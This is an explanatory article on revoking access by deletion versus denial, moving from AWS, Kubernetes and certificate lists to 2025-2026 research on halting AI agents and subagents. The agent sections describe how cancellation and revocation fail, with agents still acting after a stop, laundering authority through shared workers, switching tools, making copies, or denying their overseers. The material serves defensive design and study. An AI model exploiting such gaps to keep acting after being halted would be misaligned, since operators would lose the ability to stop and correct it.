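According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS cannot recall temporary security credentials before they expire, but it evaluates their permissions each time someone uses them. A denial can therefore block requests made with credentials that are still valid.

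AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* sets out the procedure. When an administrator chooses to revoke a role's active sessions, AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies all actions on all resources. The policy has one condition, which compares the time AWS issued the credentials with a cutoff:

$$refused(s) \iff issued(s) < cutoff$$

Suppose the cutoff is 10:05. Once the policy has taken effect, every request from a session started at 10:00 fails. A session started at 10:06 works normally because its credentials are newer than the cutoff.

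The denial therefore does not prevent anyone from getting new credentials. If John can still log in and assume the role, he can get new ones by doing so again. AWS intends this, because the procedure is for credentials that have leaked to someone who cannot log in, and legitimate users can authenticate again and continue working. In Cramer and Casini's terms this is a non-resilient denial, although AWS needs only a date to implement it, whereas they needed shields.

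To exclude John himself, an administrator also has to stop him from assuming the role, and should do so before setting the cutoff. If the administrator sets the cutoff at 10:05 and removes John's right to the role at 10:08, John can start a session at 10:06 and keep it until it expires. Disabling his account may not be enough. AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that a disabled user who is still logged in to the company's AWS portal can go on assuming roles until an administrator removes that access.

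The procedure also affects everyone else who uses the role. AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. New sessions may also fail for some of them, because AWS's command-line program stores credentials until they expire. These users have to delete the stored copy before they can continue.

In AWS, too, denying can be safer than deleting. A storage area can have its own policy that gives a role access, independently of the role's policy. If an administrator only removes permissions from the role, its sessions can still do whatever the storage area's policy allows. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, an explicit denial in the role's policy prevents this. The storage area's policy is like C's grant to D on table T, which B could override with a denial but could not delete.

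### Sessions in a second role

AWS lets people use one role to assume another, which it calls role chaining. Suppose John starts a session in role 1 at 10:00 and uses it at 10:02 to start a session in role 2. An administrator then revokes all role 1 sessions that started before 10:05.

The denial on role 1 does not affect John's session in role 2. A dated denial on a role affects only credentials that the role issued, and role 2 issued the credentials for this session. John can no longer use his old session in role 1 to open further sessions, but his existing session in role 2 works until it expires. The denial is local, like B's denial of D in the 1997 model.

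AWS reports the same problem with a denial aimed at John by name. Each session has a name, and John can choose a different one when he opens a session in a second role. The denial does not match the new name, so he keeps his access.

One remedy is to set a cutoff on role 2 as well. But the administrator has to know which roles John might have reached, and each cutoff interrupts everyone who uses that role.

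The other remedy is a source identity, a label that identifies the original user. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change this label during a session and that it carries over when one role assumes another. An administrator can therefore deny every request with John's label. AWS can apply such a rule across an organization, except in its management account, where administrators have to attach the rule directly to the roles.

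The table assumes that the label was there from the beginning and that both roles are outside the management account. Mary is another user of role 1.

| Session | Cutoff of 10:05 on role 1 | Cutoff of 10:05 on both roles | Denial of John's source identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, role 1, from 10:00 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Mary, role 1, from 10:01 | Refused | Refused | Works |
| John, role 2, from 10:02 | Works | Refused | Refused |
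| John, role 1, from 10:06 | Works | Works | Refused |

The source identity gives the best result in every row if the aim is to exclude only John. It resembles the labelled grants that Griffiths and Wade proposed in 1976, except that at AWS the label triggers a denial instead of a deletion.

The denial rule works only if somebody sets the label at the start of the session. A session without a label does not match the rule, so AWS does not refuse it. Administrators can require a label before anyone may assume a role, and they can limit its values. They need to do both, because AWS does not control the value and John might otherwise enter someone else's name.

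AWS carries the label from role 1 to role 2 only if role 1 has permission to set it and role 2 accepts it from role 1. If either permission is missing, AWS blocks John from assuming role 2 rather than letting him assume it without the label.

### How long the denial takes to arrive

According to AWS's documentation, a policy change may take a few minutes to take effect, so the AWS console sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future. If an administrator revokes sessions at 10:04:30, the cutoff is about 10:05:00, which also covers sessions opened just after the click.

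The 30 seconds do not make the policy arrive sooner. If it takes three minutes to reach a region, a thief with credentials from 10:00 can use them there until 10:07:30. The thief might also open a session in role 2, say at 10:06. Even a 10:05 cutoff on role 2 would miss that session, because it started later.

The administrator can catch it by revoking the sessions of both roles again a few minutes later. AWS then moves the cutoff forward. By then the first denial should have reached every region, so the thief can no longer use the old credentials for role 1 to open new sessions. AWS's documentation does not describe this case, but it follows from the delay and the way the cutoff works.

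### Systems with grants only

Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, has no denials in its role-based access control. A role lists permitted actions, a binding gives the role to a user or group, and users may do anything that at least one of their roles permits. To exclude user D, an administrator has to remove every binding that admits D, including those for D's groups. This scheme doesn't prevent someone from adding another binding later, which is the weakness that led Bertino and colleagues to propose denials.

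In return, the scheme fits the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, because losing a binding can only remove access, whereas losing a denial can allow access that the denial was blocking.

KeyNote, a system from the late 1990s for deciding whether to trust requests from strangers on a network, made this a formal rule. It bases each decision on signed statements, called credentials, which may come from several people. Its rule of monotonicity requires that an additional credential can never make the answer less favourable. If $C$ and $C'$ are sets of credentials, then

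$$C \subseteq C' \implies answer(C) \le answer(C')$$

A network failure that removes credentials can therefore cause a wrong refusal but never a wrong approval. Denials remove this guarantee. Suppose C grants D access and B's denial overrides the grant. If the denial is lost in transit, D is wrongly approved.

The problem is worse if the requester also delivers the credentials, because D has an incentive to hand over C's grant and leave out B's denial.

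In MariaDB, such a loss can happen inside a single database. If someone damages the record of a denial while editing it by hand, the server skips that record at startup and writes a warning to the error log. The user can then use the denied permission. If the server skipped a damaged grant in the same way, the user would only lose access.

AWS's dated denial never applies to long-term access keys, because they carry no issue time. If John also had such a key, he would keep his access until the administrator disabled the key.

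Certificate revocation lists are the best-known case in which denials have to be distributed to the parties that check them. A certificate authority signs certificates that vouch for websites and other parties. To withdraw a certificate before it expires, the authority adds its serial number to a signed list, and anyone who receives a certificate is supposed to check the latest list. If the authority publishes a list at 9:00, revokes a certificate at 10:05 and publishes the next list at 17:00, anyone relying on the 9:00 list will accept the revoked certificate for almost seven more hours. An attacker who can block the download may gain more time if the software accepts certificates when it cannot get a list.

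The objection is strong, but part of it applies to deletion as well. A system without denials avoids the risk of losing one, but its servers can still fail to receive a revocation. Suppose two servers hold copies of C's grant to D, and C revokes it. If the message reaches only one server, D can still get in through the other. Similarly, John's session continued for 11 hours after his login was deleted.

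### Limiting the damage from a lost denial

Short credential lifetimes help with both kinds of loss. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, the shortest period AWS offers, a lost denial matters for at most 15 minutes, provided the issuer knows about the denial and refuses to renew the credential. A missing renewal then leads to a refusal, just as a missing grant does. Short lifetimes also increase traffic and dependence on the issuer. Covering 12 hours takes 48 credentials instead of one, and if the issuer fails, everyone loses access within 15 minutes.

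A system can also check permissions when they are used, as AWS does. Then nobody has to deliver the denial to John or trust him to present it. But a large service checks requests in many places, and the denial still has to reach all of them, which is why AWS warns of a delay of a few minutes. This part of the objection mostly does not apply to a single database with one catalogue.

If the system has to rely on copies of a list, it can refuse requests when its copy is too old. With a maximum age of $\Delta$, the rule becomes

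$$allow \iff grant \ \wedge\ user \notin list \ \wedge\ now - date(list) \le \Delta$$

A recent list now works like a credential, because the system denies access without evidence that the authority had not excluded the user at a certain time. An attacker who blocks the list can use a revoked permission for at most $\Delta$. The list must also be complete, because a recent list with one missing entry would still admit the user whose entry is missing. The authority can sign the list as a whole, so that removing an entry invalidates the signature.

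If a system refuses all access when its list is older than $\Delta$, an attacker who blocks updates for longer than that locks out every user, including the administrators who might restore the list. A hospital may prefer to accept a list that is a few hours old so that doctors can still reach patient records, while a bank may prefer to stop payments. With a $\Delta$ of five minutes, a six-minute outage stops all work, but with a $\Delta$ of a day, a dismissed employee may keep access until the next morning.

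## Studies of revocation among AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as a language model that works in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and observing the result before planning the next. An agent can start subagents to do parts of a large task. For example, an agent that handles customer complaints might start one subagent to look up orders and another to issue refunds. Each subagent needs authority for its part, often in the form of a credential or a signed record that names the tool and the limits on its use. If subagents can pass this authority on, the records form chains like those on table T.

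When a database user loses the right to read a table, the user's next query fails. Halting an agent is harder because it may already have started work elsewhere. A refund subagent, for example, may have scheduled a payment for midnight, put a message in another company's queue or given a credential to a third agent. The payment does not depend on the subagent running, so it can still go through after an operator shuts the subagent down.

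Chains of authority can also cross organizations. A company can halt every agent in a system it runs alone, but Reid and colleagues point out that it can no longer do so once other organizations' agents take part.

Most of this research is in preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Researchers proposed the designs for withdrawing single grants, for barriers and for self-modifying agents in preprints, and tested them on their own test suites. The study of stop controls is also a preprint, but it tests other people's software. A paper on revocations that fail to reach every checkpoint is due at a conference in November 2026, and one of its experiments uses an agent and tasks from an outside benchmark.

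### Which subagents lose authority

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that when an agent withdraws a grant, any other agent should keep its authority as long as at least one valid chain still connects it to a root. A root is a party that everyone trusts as a source of authority, like the owner in the database models, except that there can be several.

Let *G* be the graph of all grants of a permission and *reach(G)* the set of agents with a chain from a root. If someone withdraws grant *e*, the agents that lose authority are

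$$T(e, G) = reach(G) \setminus reach(G \setminus \{e\})$$

A program can find which agents lose their authority when a grant *e* is revoked by following the grants outward from the roots twice, once with *e* and once without it. The agents it reaches only with *e* lose their authority.

Suppose a root authorizes A and B, both of them authorize C, and C authorizes D. If A withdraws its grant to C, the shared subagent, C and D keep their authority through B. A tree cascade would halt both, because it cuts off the recipient of the withdrawn grant and every agent below it.

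The rule ignores the dates of grants, so it can revoke fewer of them than System R's cascade. If B revoked D's permission on table T under this rule, C's grant to D would support everything D had granted, and nobody would lose access.

A cascade can also cut off too few agents. If C and D belong to different companies and C's only authority comes from A, both should stop when A withdraws its grant. A revocation that covers only the records of C's company stops C but misses D. Existing tools have such limits; in Kubernetes, for example, deleting a role binding affects only one namespace, a separate area within the system.

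### Replaying 500 workflows

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows in LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces. Each trace records which agents called each other and which permissions they passed on.

In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent (an agent that had given it authority). Liu and colleagues then selected 320 withdrawals in which the subagent losing authority from one parent had another parent. Their rule kept the subagent working in all 320 cases, while a tree cascade cut it off every time.

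The tree cascade always cuts off the recipient by definition, so its result was guaranteed. The 320 cases probably represent only 16 different situations, because each combination ran 20 times with the same structure. The figure of 13 of 25 is more informative, because it shows that shared subagents arise easily in ordinary-looking workflows. But Liu and colleagues chose those workflows, so the figure does not measure how common shared subagents are in real deployments.

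They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had several predecessors. This suggests that the structure is common, but the graphs show only the order in which steps can run, and one step can follow another without receiving any authority from it.

Revocation limited to one company's records produced worse results. It found exactly the right agents in 49% of 1,960 withdrawals. It missed at least one affected agent in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company.

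### Two withdrawals at once

Calculating the effect of each removal separately can give the wrong answer when several grants are removed together. Suppose A and B both withdraw their grants to C. A's withdrawal alone would leave C with authority through B, and B's alone would leave C with authority through A. Each calculation gives an empty set, and so does their union, but C no longer has any chain to a root.

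The program therefore has to remove both grants before it checks who is still connected. For a set *R* of withdrawn grants, the formula becomes

$$T(R, G) = reach(G) \setminus reach(G \setminus R)$$

The program can also process the withdrawals one at a time, provided it updates the graph between them. The error arises only if it compares each withdrawal with the original graph.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs. Combining the separate answers for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Random graphs cannot show how often this would happen in practice, but operators are likely to withdraw several grants at once during an emergency, when a missed agent could do the most harm.

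### Checking a withdrawal at another company

VERA lets a service at another company check a claim that C has lost its authority without asking a central server. The service receives signed records of the relevant grants and withdrawals. A dishonest sender could leave out B's grant to make it appear that C has lost its authority. To prevent this, the organization that runs C signs a list of every grant C has accepted, and the service compares the records with that list. Liu and colleagues removed a grant from each of 260 claims, and VERA rejected them all.

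A service using VERA still needs the latest withdrawals. Liu and colleagues leave their delivery to a separate system, so VERA's result can be correct for the records the service holds but out of date.

VERA also does not let A stop C while B's grant remains. This is appropriate if A has no more work for C, but not if A has discovered that C is leaking data. Liu and colleagues suggest revoking all of an agent's authority in cases such as a stolen key. Their rule does not cover permissions that two parents must approve together, because it treats each parent's grant as sufficient on its own.

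### Cancelling a task that has already begun

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used no language model. Each one started a tool, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. The action could still take effect in all six frameworks.

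Whether cancellation worked often depended on how the tool ran. In three of the Python frameworks, it stopped tools that the framework could interrupt directly but not tools running in a separate thread. An operator who presses the same button for two tools may therefore stop only one of them.

The frameworks differed more in how they handled time limits. One did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt. Another reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, and the tool's action still took effect. In three others, the action could take effect after the framework had reported a timeout. These differences suggest the failures are avoidable.

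Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. Tools must get approval from the gate before they act, and it rejects actions from cancelled runs. It blocked the failures Khan had measured in all six frameworks, provided every action went through it. A tool that contacts a bank directly would bypass the gate, just as it bypasses the framework's cancellation.

Platforms can also isolate the agent itself. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform runs each agent in a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. This should stop an agent that ignores a cancellation, but it would not by itself recall a payment the agent had already scheduled with another service.

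### A barrier at the service that performs the action

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, preprint, September 2026) deals with work that has already left the agent. In one example, two roots support a shared worker. The first root's task has put a message in a queue and made a reservation at an outside service. An operator cancels the task, revokes its token (the credential it started with) and sees its process exit. But the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

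Their protocol gives each root's authority a version number. To withdraw version 1, the system takes these steps:

1. It retires version 1 in the root's records, so nobody can issue that authority or pass it on any more.
2. It tells every service that performs actions for the root to set up a barrier, which stores the lowest version the service will accept.
3. Each service compares the version behind an action with this minimum at the moment when it would accept the action.

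The barrier's rule is

$$refused(action) \iff version(action) < minimum$$

If the minimum version is 2, the service refuses the queued purchase because it depends on version 1. The service does not need to find the message, the worker or the original agent.

Zhu and Wang tested this with a worker that reported that it had scheduled an action, received and confirmed a cancellation, and then submitted the action. The work was therefore under way before the runs began to differ.

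| What happened after the worker scheduled the action | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Action accepted in both |
| Cancellation and retirement of the root's authority, no barrier | 1 | Action accepted |
| Cancellation, retirement and a barrier | 2 | Action rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart of the system's records | 1 | Action rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the records before the retirement | 1 | Action rejected |

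The test had few runs, but the program was deterministic, so more would probably have added little. The comparison shows that the barrier caused the rejections, because the action could still go through when the authority was retired without one. The larger limitation is that the test ran locally, using harmless records as actions and no outside services, so it does not show how well or how quickly real services could install such barriers.

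Zhu and Wang base their argument on what process exit and token revocation mean, and did not test either. A process can exit while its messages remain in a queue, and revoking a token does not necessarily affect credentials derived from it or actions that a service has already accepted. The argument is sound, and AWS documents a similar case, in which a session in a second role continues after an administrator revokes the first role's sessions.

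They apply the same reasoning to two protocols that many agents use. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Both define cancellation as a cooperative request, so some work may continue even after a cancellation is confirmed.

### How the barrier resembles a denial

The barrier works like a denial because it overrides authority at the moment of use and does not rely on deleting every copy of the grant. The queued message may still carry a signed record of a grant that was valid when the agent sent it, and deleting the grant from the root's records would not change that copy. The service refuses the action because its own record marks the authority as no longer valid.

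Among the databases and cloud services, the closest match to the barrier is AWS's dated denial, which blocks old sessions but allows new ones. If the root later issues a grant with version 2, actions under that grant can pass the barrier, so it is not resilient in the terms of the 2001 classification. Nobody can lift the barrier to restore the old authority, as they could with the 1997 denial, so an operator who wants to pause an agent for an hour would have to issue new grants afterwards.

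A short period always passes between retiring the authority and setting up the barriers. If a service accepts an action during this period, the protocol does not undo it. The service must record that it accepted the action before its barrier was in place, so that the operator knows which actions were accepted.

The system reports that the authority has stopped working only when every registered service has provided evidence. If a service cannot report whether it has work left, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. Two services can both report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them, so the system matches every message sent with a record of what happened to it.

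### Moving shared work to another root

A barrier against one root should not halt work that another root supports. For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang's system records which roots are sufficient to authorize it and which ones it is using. If either root A or root B is sufficient, and the worker is using A's authority, the system can move the remaining work to B when A withdraws.

Switching the work to B requires a new decision under B's current authority. The switch must happen in a single step, and the worker cannot use it to change or widen the task. If the work needed both roots from the start, it cannot continue under B's authority alone. Zhu and Wang tested one case of each kind, and their system allowed the switch in the first and refused the action in the second.

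The move resembles reassignment because work continues in the name of someone who still has authority. But reassignment puts grants in the revoker's name, while this move gives the work to another root that could already have authorized it. It also adds to VERA's rule that a shared subagent still has authority through B. A purchase that the subagent began for A should not continue merely because the subagent also works for B.

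### Barriers that do not arrive

A barrier has to reach every place that checks requests. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when it does not reach some of them, which is the equivalent, for agents, of losing a denial. Their system had eight gateways, programs between the agents and their tools that kept local copies of the agents' authority. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. In the failure test, one receiver stored the revocation and confirmed its arrival but could not forward it.

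The four gateways that missed the revocation continued to allow requests, and 112 of 225 requests took effect in each of 30 repetitions. None took effect when delivery was normal. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to those gateways, so the proportion does not measure how often deliveries fail in practice. The test shows that the receiver's confirmation could not be used to tell a successful revocation from one that half the gateways had missed. The results were identical on a second set of machines.

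The researchers then tested a language-model agent from an outside benchmark on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked its authority after its first request and let it react freely to the results. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 later requests. When delivery failed, they allowed 344 requests, which led to 145 changes. The agent probably made so few requests with normal delivery because it could give up after a refusal.

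Liu and colleagues conclude that an operator should treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation and separate records from the tools show that no forbidden action took effect during a fixed period. The arrival of a message is not enough. Even when both conditions are met, the operator can conclude only that the revocation is complete for the gateways on its list.

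### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Letting authority expire unless someone keeps renewing it reduces the dependence on delivering revocations. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies this to agents that start large groups of subagents. With existing revocation methods, subagents may continue for minutes or hours after an operator shuts down the system, because services need a network connection to a central authority to learn about the revocation.

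In Deochake's protocol, a subagent's credential works only while its parent keeps producing heartbeats, which are regular signed proofs that the parent is still running. A service can check them with a stored public key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. The service refuses a request if the latest heartbeat is too old, as with a maximum age for revocation lists. With a limit of 30 seconds, a subagent can act for at most 30 seconds after its parent's last heartbeat, even if the network fails and no revocation arrives. If the service's clock runs slow, this period is longer.

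Losing a message now causes a refusal instead of an approval, as with the short-lived credentials in the previous section. However, a parent crashing now has the same effect as an operator halting it. If the complaints agent crashes for a minute, its refund subagent stops too, although nobody wanted to revoke its authority. A shared subagent would need a separate credential from each parent to keep working when one parent stops.

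Expiry also does not cancel requests that a service has already accepted. If the refund subagent used a valid credential to schedule a midnight payment, the payment goes through unless the service checks the credential again at midnight. Zhu and Wang therefore treat heartbeats as useful in a shutdown but hold that the shutdown still needs barriers.

### Agents that are replaced, copied or rolled back

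Some agents can change their own code, create copies of themselves or return to an earlier version, which raises the question of whether a new version should inherit the old one's authority. In the preprint *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (October 2026), Zhu and Wang argue that authority should belong to a particular generation of an agent, and that having the same code is not enough to hold it.

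In one example, an agent authorized to spend 100 units of money produces two successors. If each inherits the full grant, they can spend 200 units between them, although nobody authorized more than 100. The system cannot detect this by checking each successor separately. The protocol therefore divides the remaining budget among the successors. When a new version replaces an old one, the system activates the new version and blocks the old one in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both active.

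If an operator revokes an agent's authority, every descendant that depends on it also loses authority, as if a denial had been applied to the whole chain. This includes descendants that are offline at the time, because the service checks their line of descent when they next try to act. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent root.

An agent cannot regain revoked authority through a rollback. An operator may restore code from last week, but the system treats the result as a new generation that needs its own authorization. The rollback does not restore money the agent has spent since then or make an old credential valid again. Otherwise, restoring a backup would undo a revocation that nobody had decided to reverse.

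Zhu and Wang ran a suite of 32 test decisions through two interfaces. All 64 results matched the expected ones, with 28 actions allowed and 36 denied. They repeated the decisions with modified agents from two public projects. Matching the expected results shows that the program follows the rules, but not that the tests cover every way a self-modifying agent could keep its authority.

The model also allows each generation only one parent, which excludes agents that combine authority from several. It therefore does not cover what should happen to a shared subagent when an operator revokes one of its parents.

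### Third parties who have not heard of the revocation

A company that has halted its agent may still have obligations to outsiders. In common-law countries, a company can remain bound by the dealings of someone it authorized, even after withdrawing that authority, if the other side still reasonably believes the person has it. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and notifying the other side normally ends it.

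Suppose a company's purchasing agent has ordered parts from the same supplier every week. The company revokes the agent's authority at 10:00, but an order the agent placed in a queue reaches the supplier at 10:05. The company's records show that the agent had no authority, but the supplier had no way to know this and may be entitled to payment. A barrier that stops the order from leaving the company avoids a dispute. If the order might get through anyway, the company should also notify the supplier.

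The doctrine was developed for people, and it is unsettled how far courts will apply it to software. But a company is unlikely to escape responsibility just by blaming the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

They also point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the underlying authority was valid. They think that, given the known risks, a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI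 developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

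## Deleting, reassigning or denying when subagents must be halted

Suppose the operator of an online shop runs two orchestrators, which are agents that divide a task among subagents. O handles complaints and Q handles supplier invoices. The operator gives both permission to make payments, with the grant option. O passes the permission, also with the grant option, to W, which handles refunds. W authorizes V, which pays small refunds, and S, which sends payments in batches. Q also authorizes S, so S is a shared subagent. At W's request, S has queued a batch of refunds for midnight.

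At 10 p.m. O notices that W is refunding orders that nobody placed. W has to stop, along with everything that acts only on W's authority. That includes V and the midnight batch, but not S's work for Q.

### Who stops

O can respond in five ways. In the table, the local and separate denials follow the 1997 rules. The chain-wide denial is resilient and overrides every grant to W.

| What O does | W | V | S | Midnight batch |
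|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes W's permission with a cascade | Stops | Stops | Works for Q | Refused |
| Revokes it without a cascade (reassignment) | Stops | Works, through O | Works, through O and Q | Sent, under O's grant |
| Issues a local denial to W | Stops | Works, through W | Works, through W and Q | Sent |
| Issues separate denials to W, V and S | Stops | Stops | Stops, even for Q | Refused |
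| Issues a chain-wide denial to W | Stops | Stops | Works for Q | Refused while the denial lasts |

Only the cascade and the chain-wide denial stop exactly what O wants to stop. The cascade deletes O's grant to W and W's grants to V and S, while the chain-wide denial makes the same three grants inactive.

After the local denial, V keeps paying refunds, and neither W nor O can withdraw V's permission directly. To stop V, O would have to deny V as well or revoke W's permission with a cascade.

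The last column assumes that the payment service checks the batch again at midnight and looks up the grant under which S queued it. If the service does not check again, the refunds go out whatever O does. If it checks only whether S may make payments, Q's grant is enough, and separate denials are the only method that stops the batch. Otherwise, W's refunds would go out on a permission that Q gave S for paying invoices, which Zhu and Wang describe as laundering authority through a shared worker.

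W could exploit the same gap after the halt. It can no longer pay anyone itself, but it can still ask S to make payments while its program is running. The service therefore has to identify which grant S is using for each payment.

### Stopping W's program

None of the five methods ends W's program. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware, and the power supply. Withdrawing a permission acts at the interfaces. An agent that loses one tool may try another, so if O blocks only bank payments, W might start issuing store credit.

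The operator will usually want to cancel the program too, but agent tools offer limited help. According to *Airlock* (2026), an operator using the Agent2Agent protocol has to list and cancel tasks one by one, and CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations. None of the controls *Airlock* compares can find the agents that have used a faulty output. If W gave Q a false list of suppliers, Q may pay them on its own authority, and revoking or denying W's permission would not prevent that.

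Requiring approval for W's actions would not reliably halt W either. Khan found that while one action waited for approval, another from the same step could take effect before anyone could respond. This happened in every framework that could run the test.

### Q authorizes W again

Suppose Q, unaware of the problem, wants help with invoices and grants W the permission at 10:30 p.m. W can then make payments again if O used a cascade or reassignment, but if O used any of the denials, the system records Q's grant and W cannot use it.

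After a cascade, Q's grant at least restores no other agent's authority, because W's grants to V and S were deleted. V remains without authority until someone authorizes it again. In systems that keep the grants W made as dormant records, a grant from Q with the grant option would also restore V's authority, even though Q may not know V exists. A non-resilient chain-wide denial has the same weakness.

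A denial is therefore safer if W is faulty, but if O merely had no more refunds to process, the denial only hinders Q.

### W has a copy

Suppose W started a copy of itself, W2, at 9 p.m. and authorized it to make payments. W2 then depends on W, as V does. A cascade or a chain-wide denial stops W2 even if O does not know it exists. A local denial leaves W2 running, and so do separate denials if O does not know about W2. Reassignment also leaves W2 running, and it makes O the grantor of W2's permission.

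If Q starts and authorizes the copy, none of the five methods stops it, because the copy's authority does not come from W. The operator could ban W's program, but that would also halt any instances that work properly, and a rebuilt version might no longer match the ban.

A revocation needs an existing grant, but a denial, as Cramer and Casini note, can apply to someone who does not have the permission yet. An operator who knows the copy's identity can therefore exclude W2 before anyone authorizes it.

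### The denial does not arrive

The payment service may have several gateways, each with its own copy of the grants. If O's denial doesn't reach one of them, W can keep paying people through that gateway, just as it could if a revocation were lost. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for systems shared between organizations, leaves issuers the usual choice between distributing evidence of a revocation and using short-lived grants.

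Liu and colleagues, who proposed VERA, suggest a way to estimate how much an agent can do on outdated authority:

$$\text{actions} = v \,(TTL + \delta)$$

Here *v* is the rate at which the agent acts, *TTL* is how long a gateway may rely on its stored copy, and *δ* is the delivery delay. If W makes two payments a second, copies last 60 seconds and delivery takes 5 seconds, W can make 130 payments after O's decision. The estimate applies to both revocations and denials, but only if the gateway stops using its copy when the TTL expires.

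If a gateway loses its record of a denial, though, it lets W's payments through, which losing a grant would not do. O can reduce this risk by also deleting its own grant to W. Losing the denial then matters only if someone else has authorized W.

In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), the program that carries out agents' actions rejects any action with serious consequences if it cannot get current revocation data. It also records which version of the data it used for each decision. CrewAI can run a check before each tool call, but *Airlock* reports that some errors in the check let the call go ahead.

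### The alarm was false

Now suppose the orders were real and O had searched the wrong database. O only has to remove one record after a local or chain-wide denial, or three after separate denials. After a cascade or a reassignment, O and W have to issue their grants again with the same spending limits as before. After a reassignment, O also has to withdraw its own grants to V and S.

Lifting the denial can cause trouble if W's jobs are still waiting. If the payment service kept the midnight batch in the queue and O lifts the denial at 3 a.m., the batch may go out and pay customers whom the operator has already paid by hand. Resuming from a saved state can cause similar problems. In CrewAI, according to *Airlock*, a replay runs every later task again.

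*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore recommends that any way of interrupting agents should come with a safe procedure for resuming their work. It also calls for reliable tracking of the work agents have delegated, because without it the operator would not know that the batch existed.

### O loses its own permission

A month later, the operator revokes O's permission with a cascade. This deletes O's grant to W and, under the 1997 rules, O's denial of W too. W stays out unless it has another grant. If Q's grant from 10:30 p.m. is still in the catalogue, W can now use it, even though O halted W for making false refunds. The cascade would not delete a denial issued by the operator.

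If O had originally used a cascade, there would be no denial to lapse, but W would have regained access through Q's grant on the first evening. After a reassignment or a local denial, V's authority still depends on O, so V stops when O loses its permission. S continues to work for Q.

### What studies of agents can settle

No published experiment appears to have compared deletion with denial by halting the same agents both ways. The comparison here is therefore based on how the methods are defined and on tests of individual mechanisms.

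The closest study, *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), compares systems that delete dependent grants in a cascade with systems that keep them as dormant records. Its model has no denials, but the results are relevant to a chain-wide denial because that also leaves inactive grants in the catalogue.

Saving memory is a weak reason to prefer deletion. Choi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, systems that delete dormant grants and systems that keep them both need memory proportional to the square of the number of agents. With five agents and one permission, as in the example, their definitions allow about 33.6 million different sets of grants if the system keeps dormant ones and about 27.6 million if it deletes them. Distinguishing between the sets takes 25 bits in either case.

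They also tested whether language models could tell who keeps a permission after a revocation. Each test used a pair of histories in which everyone had the same permissions at first, but the same revocation had opposite results for the agent in question. Four open-weight models that saw only short extracts got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted source also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The low scores probably reflect missing information as much as poor reasoning, since a short extract can omit the grant that matters. Even so, a program with the full records should decide whether S keeps its authority, rather than an orchestrator relying on its memory of who authorized whom.

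### The case for denial

Because a denial is easy to reverse, O can act on weaker evidence. O might halt W after 10 suspicious refunds instead of waiting for 100. But if halting W seems harmless, O may do it too often, and every false alarm interrupts V's work.

A denial also preserves the record of what W authorized, which helps an investigator find V and W2. A separate log could preserve the same information after a deletion, but someone would have to reissue the grants from the log to restore them.

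A denial that holds against new grants is useful because Q can authorize W without asking anyone. If the operator had to approve every new grant, it could turn down Q's request, and a denial would add little. But requiring approval for every grant would slow down orchestrators that start many subagents, and the operator could still approve one by mistake.

### The case for deletion

A cascade deletes all the authority that depended on O's grant, so none of it is left to reactivate. With a denial, W's grants stay in the catalogue, and one careless command can reactivate them all, including the grant to W2. The operator can limit this risk by giving every grant an expiry date or by deleting W's grants once the investigation is over.

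Denials also accumulate. If the shop starts 1,000 subagents a day and halts 1 percent of them, it will have 3,650 denials after a year, most of them for subagents that no longer exist. The operator can discard a denial once the subagent's last credential has expired, provided no new agent ever receives the old identity.

Agents might also deny one another, which is a more serious problem. Under the 1997 rules, W could deny O before O acts, just as F could deny B on table T. To remove that denial, the operator would have to revoke O's permission with a cascade and then set up O's branch again. In a system without denials, W could only withdraw grants it had made.

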